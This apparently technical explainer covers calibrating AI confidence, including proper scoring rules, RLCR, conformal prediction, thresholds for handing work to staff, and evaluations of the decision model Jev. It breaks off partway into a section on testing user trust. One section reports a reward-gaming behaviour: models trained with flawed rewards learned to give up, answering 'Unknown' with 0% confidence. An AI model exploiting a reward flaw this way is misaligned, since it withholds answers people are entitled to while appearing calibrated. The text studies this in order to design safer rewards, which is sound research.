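To train a model to state its confidence accurately, developers need a penalty that is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. Such a penalty is called a proper scoring rule.

Penalising a model by the plain gap between its confidence and the outcome favours overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. With a confidence of 0.7, the gap is 0.3 when the model is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.42. Raising the confidence to 1.0 lowers the average to 0.30.

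Squaring the gap fixes the problem. If the true chance is *p* and the model states *q*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Changing *q* affects only the first term, which is zero when *q* = *p*. This penalty is the Brier score, which was introduced in weather forecasting in 1950. The logarithmic score, −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, is also proper.

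A proper scoring rule is not enough on its own, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The Brier penalty is then zero, while an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, given with 70% confidence, has an expected penalty of 0.21.

### RLCR: a reward for being right and knowing it

Damani and colleagues proposed a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) in July 2025. It subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward for correctness:

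reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward simplifies to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if it states a confidence of 0.7, and 0.40 if it states 1.0. A model that states its true chance of being right, *p*, earns *p*² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

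The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the passages needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. The researchers tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

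| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

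RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question it was trained on, without running a second model. On other datasets it still did better than the alternatives, but its average calibration error was large, at 21 percentage points. A developer who trained a chatbot this way on encyclopedia questions could not assume that its confidence about medicines would be accurate.

Later tests also suggest that RLCR can lower accuracy by more than the one point in this table. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. It got 59.5% of similar problems right when trained with the correctness reward and 52.1% when trained with RLCR.

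### Rewards that teach a model to give up

RLCR's reward is only one way to combine correctness and calibration. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which combinations are safe. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. The average reward is

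*p* *f*(*c*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*c*)

For honesty to pay best, the slope of this expression has to be zero at *c* = *p*, which gives

*f*′(*c*) / (*c* − 1) = *g*′(*c*) / *c*

This shared value must never be positive, so that higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. At the lowest confidence, a right answer must also earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets all these conditions, with a shared value of −2.

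Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the last condition, because an honest answer then earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, which is negative when *p* is below 50%. With a 40% chance of being right, the model loses 0.08 on average by answering honestly, but it loses nothing by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to do this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on their own version of HotpotQA with missing passages and measured accuracy at three difficulty levels.

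| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the unsafe rewards, the model gave up most often on hard questions, sometimes by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Doubling the penalty made almost no difference on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to about zero on a harder set.

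A safe reward can still give poor results. Training with one reward that met all the conditions and punished overconfidence especially hard lowered accuracy on the easier problems in that harder set from 53% to 33%. The theory describes the behaviour that the reward favours, but training may not produce it.

"Unknown" may be a better reply from a model than a guess with a 20% chance of being right, especially about medicines. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should state that it lacks information or attempt an answer with very low confidence. Developers who want a model to abstain can reward that explicitly, rather than letting it learn to abstain by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

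The team also designed safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. The trained models' biases generally followed the expected order, except for one model that often formatted its answers wrongly. A developer could therefore choose a more cautious reward for a medical chatbot than for a quiz game, if accuracy doesn't fall too much.

### Rewarding agreement in meaning

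Yu and colleagues avoid stated numbers altogether. Their method, CSR, trains the model so that its right answers agree with one another and its wrong answers don't, which makes semantic entropy more reliable. It samples eight answers per question in training and gives each one the reward

*Q* + *λ*[*Q* *s* + (1 − *Q*)(1 − *s*)]

where *Q* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *s* is the share of the other answers that agree with it, and *λ* sets the strength of the agreement part.

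Suppose five of the eight answers are right and agree, two share the same mistake, and one makes a different mistake. With *λ* = 1, each right answer earns 1 + 4/7 = 1.57, each of the matching mistakes earns 6/7 = 0.86, and the lone mistake earns 1. This discourages the model from repeating a mistake, which is the case where semantic entropy fails. The agreement part alone would reward the lone mistake more than the right answers, so the method keeps the reward for correctness and increases *λ* only gradually.

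The researchers trained a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model on HotpotQA and tested them on four datasets. CSR had a lower average calibration error than RLCR (0.11–0.13 versus 0.16–0.20) and a higher AUROC (0.80–0.87 versus 0.68–0.70). But CSR computes its score from eight sampled answers, while RLCR uses a single number stated by the model. Semantic entropy, which also relies on sampled answers, already had an AUROC of 0.74–0.79 on the models before this training, so much of CSR's lead in AUROC comes from sampling.

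In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefit of sampling without the extra computation each time the model is used. They sample several answers to each training question, measure how much the meanings vary, and use questions with known answers to convert that variation into a probability of error. They then train the model to state this probability for an answer it has already written, which leaves the answers unchanged.

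On trivia and search questions, their version of Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a version trained on the Brier penalty. On school mathematics, which neither version had trained on, the error was 0.03 for their version and 0.33 for the Brier version. The Brier version ranked answers slightly better on both tests, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.82 on the first and a nearly equal score on the second.

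This approach can teach the new model to be confident about mistakes. If the original model gives the same wrong answer every time, the training target for that question is low uncertainty. Converting the scores into probabilities can make them right on average, but it can't separate consistent mistakes from consistent right answers.

### Rewarding confidence in the reasoning

A right answer can also follow from bad reasoning. Lee and Lee have the model state one confidence score for its answer, *c*ₐ, and another for its reasoning, *c*ᵣ. Their method, RL-ARC, starts from RLCR's reward and subtracts

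- *λ*₁(*c*ₐ − *c*ᵣ)² if the answer is right
- *λ*₂*c*ᵣ² if the answer is wrong

The model therefore loses reward if it is confident in a right answer but not in the reasoning behind it, or confident in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

On types of questions it had not been trained on, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.17 with RL-ARC and 0.22 with RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.69 with RL-ARC and 0.66 with RLCR, and its accuracy was about the same with both. For the Llama model that lost seven points of accuracy under RLCR, RL-ARC recovered more than half of the loss.

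The extra penalties make the reward improper, though. If *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 58% confidence in its answer. The method therefore lowers all confidence scores, which helps overconfident models and may explain part of the improvement, but would make a well-calibrated model underconfident. The model also assigns the reasoning score itself, and nobody checks the steps during training.

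### Comparing 21 methods

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, June 2026) compared 21 methods, most of which need no training. The tests used Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, on trivia (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The small models answered both with and without written reasoning.

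On average, Deg and EigV were best at separating right answers from wrong ones, and Deg and ConU were the best calibrated. ConU also compares sampled answers, and uses conformal prediction, a technique for producing sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate. But the averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning, with calibration errors in brackets:

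| Method | Trivia | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.88 (0.13) | 0.87 (0.05) | 0.45 (0.47) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.86 (0.08) | 0.73 (0.29) | 0.41 (0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 (0.29) | 0.73 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.20) |
| P(True) | 0.70 (0.45) | 0.71 (0.38) | 0.55 (0.60) |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.65 (0.44) | 0.66 (0.82) | 0.42 (0.66) |

None of these methods was clearly better than guessing on programming. Two programs can look different and do the same thing, or look almost identical when only one of them works, so comparing texts may be the wrong test for code.

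The ranking of the methods also changes when the model answers without reasoning. On trivia questions, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.85 and P(True) had 0.86, compared with 0.76 for Deg. For short factual answers, a developer with access to token probabilities may not need to generate extra samples.

It is less clear how far these results apply to today's leading models, which are far larger than most of those in the study. On DeepSeek-V3, which the team tested only without reasoning and with methods that need no token probabilities, Deg's AUROC for trivia was just 0.57. Ou and colleagues also concluded that larger models tend to be better calibrated, because they had lower uncertainty scores and higher accuracy. That doesn't follow, because a model that repeated its remaining mistakes more consistently would show the same pattern.

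### When one early error affects many later steps

An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a search engine. Suppose an agent has to identify the person's diabetes tablets from a photo of the box, look up their interactions with the cough medicine, and write a recommendation. If it misreads the name on the box, it can do everything else perfectly and still give dangerous advice. Its confidence in the final step may be high, and may even be justified for that step alone.

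Lin and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty that agents introduce, besides ambiguity and missing knowledge. Tools and websites can return wrong or outdated information, errors can build up from step to step, and an agent can accept another agent's confident claim without knowing how doubtful it was. Agreement between agents is weak evidence if they were trained on similar data and make the same mistakes.

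Multiplying the confidence scores for the steps of a task can give the wrong score for the whole task, even when each step's score is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. If one coin toss decides whether each of two steps succeeds, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 25%. But if both steps succeed on heads, the task has a 50% chance of success, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task always fails.

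For two steps, the exact formula is

P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₂)

where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the covariance measures how far the steps succeed and fail together. With more steps, the range of possibilities gets very wide. For 20 steps with a 95% chance each, multiplying gives 36%, but the true chance that all of them succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 95%. An agent may also notice a failed step and repeat it, in which case the task can succeed even though a step failed.

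A better target is the chance that the whole task will succeed, estimated at several points along the way. Lin and colleagues recommend checking calibration separately at each point. In tests with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, they found overconfidence at late stages that an overall average had hidden.

In the same tests, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Sampling is hard to use instead, because repeating a whole task ten times takes a lot of computation, and some actions, such as sending an order to a pharmacy, can't be repeated safely. Actions are also harder to group than answers, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on what they do.

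### Access, cost and main failures

The table counts only calls to the chatbot's own model. Methods that compare meanings usually also need a second model, and the trained methods need a large set of questions with known answers for training.

| Method | Access needed | Calls per answer | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | 1 | Different wordings split the probability, and written reasoning inflates it |
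| P(True) | Token probabilities | 2 | The model may be a poor judge of its own answer |
| Semantic entropy, Deg, EigV | Text only for most versions | Often about 10 | A repeated mistake looks certain |
| Stated number | Text only | 1 | Usually too high, and varies with wording |
| Hedging words | Text only | 1 | The same phrase means different things in different tasks |
| RLCR, RL-ARC | Model weights, for training | 1 | Much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question |
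| CSR | Model weights, for training | 8 in the tests | Still needs several samples for every answer |
| Training on sampled uncertainty (Jenane and colleagues) | Model weights, for training | 2 | Can learn to be confident about repeated mistakes |
| Stated confidence at each step of an agent's task | Text only | 1 per step | The scores don't multiply into a chance of success for the whole task |

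## Checking calibration and deciding when to hand over to a person

Whatever method produces a confidence score, someone has to compare it with answers that people know to be right or wrong before relying on it. Take a bank that uses a model to sort customers' messages. It needs to know how often an answer with 90% confidence is right, and which answers its staff should check. It could proceed like this:

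1. Take a random sample of the messages the system really receives, and have people label each one with the right answer.
2. Split the sample. Use one half to correct the scores and choose a threshold, and keep the other half to test the result.
3. Draw a reliability diagram, which compares confidence with accuracy.
4. Compute the calibration error and a measure of discrimination, such as the AUROC.
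5. If the scores are too high or too low, correct them.
6. Set the threshold above which the system acts alone.
7. Keep labelling a random sample of the automated answers, and go back to step 1 if they get worse.

### Jev, a model that returns only probabilities

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model for this kind of work. A program sends Jev a message or record, a question and a list of permitted answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The question can be yes-or-no, a rating on a scale, or a choice among up to 255 options.

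TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that the company trained Jev with "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions". Tang and Zheng (2026) note in *Typed Decision Models*, a review of the first 28 papers on such models, that Jev's architecture, training data and reward are not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely the training resembles RLCR, the published method with a similar name.

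Almeida also claims that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, costs $0.042 per million input tokens and "can't hallucinate". The last claim is true only in that Jev can't give an answer outside the list, but it can still choose the wrong one. The post defines "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", but that describes discrimination, and a model whose scores were all 20 points too high could meet that definition.

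Microsoft soon followed with a rival product, as Smith (2026) reported in October in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*. In *Language Models for Text Classification*, Raschka (2026) thinks Jev probably won't beat a classifier built for one narrow task, but is attractive because it can handle many tasks.

Besides the probabilities, Jev returns a separate number called "confidence". Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, give the formula for a question with *k* options, where *p* is the highest probability:

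confidence = (*kp* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

A probability of 0.90 becomes a confidence of 0.80 when there are two options, but stays at almost 0.90 when there are 77. A developer who sets a threshold of 0.90 has to know whether it applies to the probability or the confidence.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Samira Islam, 2026) used Banking77, a public dataset in which each message has one of 77 purposes, such as reporting a lost card.

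| Jev's confidence | Answers that were right |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (41% of all answers) | 97.5% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 44% |
| All answers (average 0.88) | 79.5% |

A reliability diagram shows the same comparison across the whole range of confidence. The software sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Jev's top bin would be close to the diagonal. The bin from 0.6 to 0.7 would be about 20 percentage points below it, and most of the answers in that bin were wrong.

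The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *n*) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers 0.9 confidence and 80 are right, and gives another 100 answers 0.6 confidence and 55 are right. The error is

½ × |0.80 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.075

Jev's error on the banking messages was 0.086.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 answers with 0.8 confidence, of which 90 are right. A single bin for all 200 answers has an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.85, so the measured calibration error is zero. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the error is 0.10.

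Narrow bins have the opposite problem of making a model look worse calibrated than it is, because each bin contains few answers. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated at 80%, the accuracy of ten such answers will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average, purely by chance. With 1,000 answers, the average gap is about 1 point. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so these random gaps add up instead of cancelling out. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* recommends avoiding bins and instead sorting the answers by confidence and plotting the running total of outcome minus confidence. The line slopes downwards wherever the model is overconfident.

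A low overall error can also hide poor calibration in one group. Brom and Weigang tested Jev and Laya, an open model with the same kind of interface, on Portuguese voice-assistant requests. After correction, one version of Laya had an overall error of 0.045, but its error for requests about dates and times was 0.312. Small samples explain some of that difference, but probably not most of it.

Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still separate right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a much larger evaluation, also used Banking77 and got nearly the same accuracy and calibration error as Islam. Keeping only the most confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 79.7% to 96.3%. Jev's scores were too high on this dataset, but they were still very useful for choosing which messages to automate.

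### Temperature scaling

The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number *T* before the softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

With logits of 2 and 0, the first answer has a probability of 88%. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 73%. A temperature below 1 raises the top probability. Developers choose the temperature *T* that gives the lowest average of −ln *p* on a labelled sample, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

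Dividing all the logits by the same positive number, called the temperature, doesn't change their order, so the model still gives the same answer to every question. But with more than two options, it can change which questions the model is most confident about. Suppose the probabilities are 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 for one question, and 0.60, 0.40 and almost 0 for another. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become about 0.47 and 0.55, so the model is now more confident in its answer to the second question.

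Islam fitted a temperature to 50 labelled messages, which cut the median calibration error on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels cut it only to 0.058, because there is only one number to adjust. Jev's high scores were nearly right, but the middle scores were much too high, and no single temperature can fix the middle scores without disturbing the high ones.

Rounding also makes probabilities harder to correct. TypeSafe returns them to two decimal places, so a zero means anything below 0.005, according to *JEV versus LLMs* (2026). Temperature scaling can't correct a zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity at any temperature. Brom and Weigang left Jev's scores uncorrected in their Portuguese test because about three-quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option. Replacing the zeros with a small positive number makes a correction possible, but the result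 then depends partly on the number chosen.

*OmniDecisionBench* (2026) shows that temperature scaling can make calibration worse. For a newer version, Jev 1.14, it improved the average of −ln *p* from 0.476 to 0.445 but raised the calibration error from 0.026 to 0.063. A few very confident mistakes add a lot to the average of −ln *p*, so fitting *T* may have lowered many scores that were already about right. This is a good reason to test any correction on the half of the sample that wasn't used to fit it.

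Two more flexible corrections are Platt scaling, which adjusts both the spread of the scores and their overall level, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as confidence rises. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), Rafe and Das used Jev to extract facts from Texas police reports of car crashes. According to Islam, Jev's probabilities there were not extreme enough, and either method cut the calibration error from 0.023 to 0.007.

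### Calibrated on which data?

Jev was overconfident on the banking messages and underconfident on the crash reports. In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) argues that such differences are unavoidable because calibration depends on both the model and the distribution of the data.

Suppose a message has wording that is 7/3 times as common in spam as in other messages. If half of a company's messages are spam, the chance that this one is spam is 70%. If a tenth are spam, the odds are 1/9 × 7/3, so the chance is 21%. A model given only the message produces the same probability for both companies, so that probability must be wrong for at least one of them.

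This shows that nobody can guarantee calibration on data they haven't seen, but not that Jev's probabilities are bad in practice. The tests by Deußer and colleagues, which covered 37 datasets and 346,009 requests, are better evidence on that question. The table gives a few of their results, along with those for Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model whose probabilities they read directly.

| Dataset | Jev's accuracy | Jev's ECE | Qwen's ECE |
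|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a language | 99.6% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| MMLU | 91.8% | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Banking77 | 79.7% | 0.087 | 0.094 |
| Financial news sentiment | 73.0% | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| Emotions in short texts | 58.5% | 0.279 | 0.249 |

Across 22 multiple-choice datasets, Jev's error was 0.028 with all answers pooled, but 0.061 with each dataset weighted equally. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22, most of all where its accuracy was low. Some of the low scores may reflect poor labels, since the emotion labels came from hashtags.

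The comparison with Qwen makes Jev's special training look less important. Across 33 datasets, the two models had almost the same average calibration error (0.074 and 0.075). Jev was more accurate on most tasks, but some of the benchmarks may have been in its training data. Jev did better on MMLU questions that need calculation than on the others, which is strange for a model that doesn't write out its working. Both open models did worse on the calculation questions than on the others.

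Calibration also depends on the type of question. When Deußer and colleagues asked one yes-or-no question per text, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 47%, and the right answer was "yes" 52% of the time. When they asked about many labels at once, such as 28 emotions, the average probability was 21%, but "yes" was right only 4% of the time. Jev answers each question separately, so its probabilities can't reflect the fact that usually only one or two emotions apply. In detecting unfair contract terms, choosing a separate threshold for each label raised F1, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75.

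Brom and Weigang also found that Jev's calibration error differed widely between kinds of text. It was 0.020 on voice-assistant requests in Portuguese and 0.171 on tweets about finance. Labels for the tweets could have been better used to train Laya than to correct Jev, since Laya became more accurate than Jev after training on just 250 labelled tweets.

### A threshold from the cost of mistakes

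Once the probabilities are right, the bank can work out which answers to automate. Suppose a mistake costs 20 and a check by a reliable member of staff costs 2. Automating an answer with a probability *p* of being right costs 20(1 − *p*) on average, so automation is cheaper when

20(1 − *p*) < 2, or *p* > 0.90

In general, the threshold is 1 − (cost of a check / cost of a mistake). Staff also make mistakes. If they get 3% of the difficult messages wrong, the expected cost of each check is 2 + 0.03 × 20 = 2.6, and the threshold falls to 0.87.

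Overconfidence makes this rule expensive. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence in each, but only 80% are right. The rule automates all of them at an expected cost of 1,000, based on 50 errors. The 200 actual errors cost 4,000, twice as much as having people check every answer.

Underconfidence can be just as wasteful. In *TypedBench* (2026), Jev correctly classified 98.4% of emails as fraudulent or not, but its calibration error was 0.123. It made so few mistakes that most of that error must be underconfidence. Suppose missing a fraudulent email is as bad as 20 false alarms, so it makes sense to flag any email with more than about a 5% chance of being fraudulent. A model that gives every harmless email a 10% chance would then flag all of them, even though it correctly rates each one as probably harmless.

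Brom and Weigang measured such costs on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, with a mistake costing ten times as much as a check. Handing every request to a person would cost 1.00 per request. With the threshold from the formula, Jev's cost was 0.25. Laya's was 0.99 with its original scores, which saved almost nothing, and 0.79 after temperature scaling.

On the same requests, checking became less useful as Jev's confidence rose. Having people check the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence removed 32 of Jev's 53 mistakes, about one for every three answers checked. The next 10% contained about one mistake for every six answers, and almost no mistakes remained after that.

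Low-confidence cases can also go to a larger model, which is cheaper than a person but may make the same mistakes as the first model. Few of the papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed report what happens to these cases.

### Promising a level of accuracy

A bank may prefer a simpler rule, such as requiring at least 95% of automated answers to be right. If it picks the lowest threshold above which 95% of answers in the labelled sample are right, its choice will partly reflect luck in that sample. The true accuracy of automated answers to new messages is then about as likely to be below 95% as above.

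Learn then Test, a statistical procedure from earlier research, leaves a margin for luck:

1. Start with the strictest threshold that leaves enough answers to test, and count the answers above it (*n*) and how many of them are right (*c*).
2. Calculate the chance that a system with an accuracy of exactly 95% would get at least *c* out of *n* right.
3. If that chance is 5% or less, accept the threshold and try the next lower one.
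4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

If the sample resembles future messages, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of picking a threshold whose true accuracy is below the target. For a 95% target, a threshold needs at least 59 labelled answers above it to pass, even if all of them are correct, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. A 99% target needs at least 299. *ThinkJev* (2026) adds that near-copies, such as messages from one template, count as a single case because they aren't independent.

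Brom and Weigang compared the two methods by drawing thousands of labelled samples of 1,000 from the same requests. These are the results for Jev in Portuguese:

| Target accuracy | Method | Samples whose threshold missed the target | Requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Obvious method | 42% | 99% |
| 95% | Learn then Test | 3% | 97% |
| 99% | Obvious method | 39% | 85% |
| 99% | Learn then Test | 1% | 34% |

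Learn then Test, the safer method, has almost no downside at 95% but a large one at 99%. Across 190 such comparisons with several models and datasets, the obvious method missed its target in more than 5% of samples in 147 comparisons, while Learn then Test did so in none.

Other studies find the same trade-off. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), thresholds chosen by their results on a sample exceeded the permitted risk in 51.7% of settings. But with a permitted risk of 5%, Learn then Test returned a threshold in only 21.3% of cases. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tested ways to silence false alarms in intensive care with a 5% limit on risk. A simple threshold silenced 83% of false alarms but stayed within the limit in only 5 of 15 runs. Learn then Test silenced 57% and stayed within the limit in all 14 runs where it returned a threshold.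 At a limit of 2%, it returned none, which is probably the right result when there isn't enough evidence.

The top of Jev's scale should be checked separately, because users will be tempted to treat a score of 1.00 as certain. In Brom and Weigang's Portuguese test, 724 of the 728 answers scored 1.00 were right (99.5%), which is consistent with a score rounded to 1.00. In Islam's test, 97.5% of the answers scored 1.00 were right, but some of the 77 purposes overlap, so a few of the answers marked wrong may be matters of opinion.

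### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a score. With 99 labelled messages and an error target of 10%, it works like this:

1. For each labelled message, calculate a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave the right answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
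3. For a new message, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If a new message gets 0.55 for "lost card", 0.30 for "stolen card" and 0.10 for "card not working", the set contains the first two. The bank could automatically handle messages with only one answer in the set and pass the others to staff with the short list.

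The method works because the new message's score is equally likely to come in any of the 100 places among the labelled scores and itself. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. For *n* labelled cases and an error target *α*, the cut-off is the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − *α*

This holds for any model, however poorly calibrated, as long as the new case and the labelled ones are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that their order carries no information, as when all of them are drawn at random from the same stream of messages.

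The guarantee is an average over such cases and over possible labelled samples, so it doesn't apply to each message or each kind of message. If 90% of messages are routine and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, the sets for the other 10%, perhaps reports of fraud, could contain it only 45% of the time, and the average would still be 90%. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the answer is right for 90% of the messages whose sets contain a single answer, which a bank that automates those messages would want to know. Learn then Test addresses that question directly. With only 99 labelled cases, the true rate for a particular sample can easily be 87% or 93%.

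*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) applies conformal prediction to hidden states in small language models such as BERT. Its score compares a text's distance from similar examples of one class with its distance from examples of the others. Users can look at those neighbouring examples as a kind of explanation. The method also raised accuracy by up to 4 points on the smallest model. The paper describes a version that calculates a separate cut-off for each class, so the guarantee holds for each class, but every class then needs enough labelled examples.

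A chatbot doesn't choose from a fixed list of answers, so Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, apply the cut-off to a version of semantic entropy calculated from several sampled answers. They use labelled questions to find the value above which the chatbot should decline to answer. In their invented example, nine of ten answers to a question about Australia's capital are "Sydney" and one is "Canberra". Before adjustment, the uncertainty is 0.55, just under the cut-off of 0.58, so the chatbot would give the wrong answer. Their method raises the uncertainty when the groups of answers look unreliable, in this case to 0.62, and the chatbot declines.

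On TriviaQA, the method had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for a score based on token probabilities. Like ordinary semantic entropy, it misses mistakes that the model repeats every time, because the adjustment leaves an uncertainty of zero unchanged. The guarantee also applies only to correctness as the software measures it, which counts an answer as right if its meaning is close enough to a reference answer. That measure might accept "safe with most diabetes tablets" when the right answer is "safe with metformin only".

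Conformal sets can reach their target coverage and still be too large to be useful. Brom and Weigang had models rate political claims on a six-level scale of truthfulness, using only the text of the claim. The sets contained the right rating about 90% of the time, but included an average of 3.9 to 4.6 of the six ratings. No confidence threshold could guarantee 90% accuracy either, since only 45% of Jev's 20 most confident answers were right. The text of a claim may not contain enough information. The models did better when they only had to say which half of the scale a claim belonged in, with 95–97% of their 100 most confident answers right.

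### When the messages change

All these guarantees depend on future messages resembling the labelled ones, and small differences can break them. Brom and Weigang chose a threshold for Jev on 1,000 English requests with a target of 95%, then applied it to a separate set of requests in 51 other languages and regional varieties. Jev's calibration error stayed between 0.009 and 0.030, but the threshold reliably met the target in only eight of the 51. The automated answers were 96.2% accurate in English, so a drop of just over one percentage point was enough to miss the target.

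Typing errors had a similar effect. They lowered Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but made the 95% threshold unreliable in 9 of 12 tests. In Laya, a single well-chosen typo could change a decision made with 99.9% confidence. "Open temperature" was classified as a weather request, but "open temprature" as a music request. The labelled sample should therefore contain the same spelling mistakes and mix of languages as the real messages.

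Calibration may also change when the model is updated. Tang and Zheng point out that nearly all the early studies tested a single version of Jev, so they can't show whether its scores keep their meaning from one version to the next. A bank should stay on a fixed version where it can, and repeat the whole check before moving to a new one.

To notice other changes, the bank has to label some of the answers it automates. It can't rely on the messages that staff already handle, because those are the ones with low confidence. In Brom and Weigang's experiments, people checked a random 5% of automated answers, or about 25 in every 500 messages. If accuracy fell from 97% to 90%, a sample of 25 would still have at most one mistake more than a quarter of the time, so the bank could miss the fall. With 100 checks, an alarm set at seven mistakes would detect the fall 88% of the time, and would go off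 in about 3% of samples if accuracy were still 97%.

The same experiments tested what to do after a change, using Laya on streams of 9,000 requests. In one stream, new kinds of request appeared partway through, and in another, some labels swapped meanings. When the model and threshold were left alone, accuracy was below the 95% target in about 95% of the later periods. Retraining every 3,000 requests reduced that share to 83% in the first stream and 62% in the second. Keeping the old model and choosing a new threshold every 500 requests reduced it more, to 37% and 21%, mainly because this sent many more requests to people, who had to label 302 of every 1,000 requests in the first stream and 572 in the second.

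## Testing whether users' trust follows accuracy

A calibrated confidence score is no use to someone who ignores it, and an explanation does harm if it makes people accept wrong answers. Developers can only find out what a display does by testing it on people. Suppose the maker of a medical chatbot is deciding whether to show its reasoning, a list of sources or a confidence score beside each answer. A test could go like this:

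1. Collect questions with known answers, along with the chatbot's answers to them. Include plenty of wrong ones, perhaps half.
2. Randomly assign people to the different displays. One group sees only the answer.
3. Ask people for their own answer, and how sure they are of it, before they see the chatbot's.
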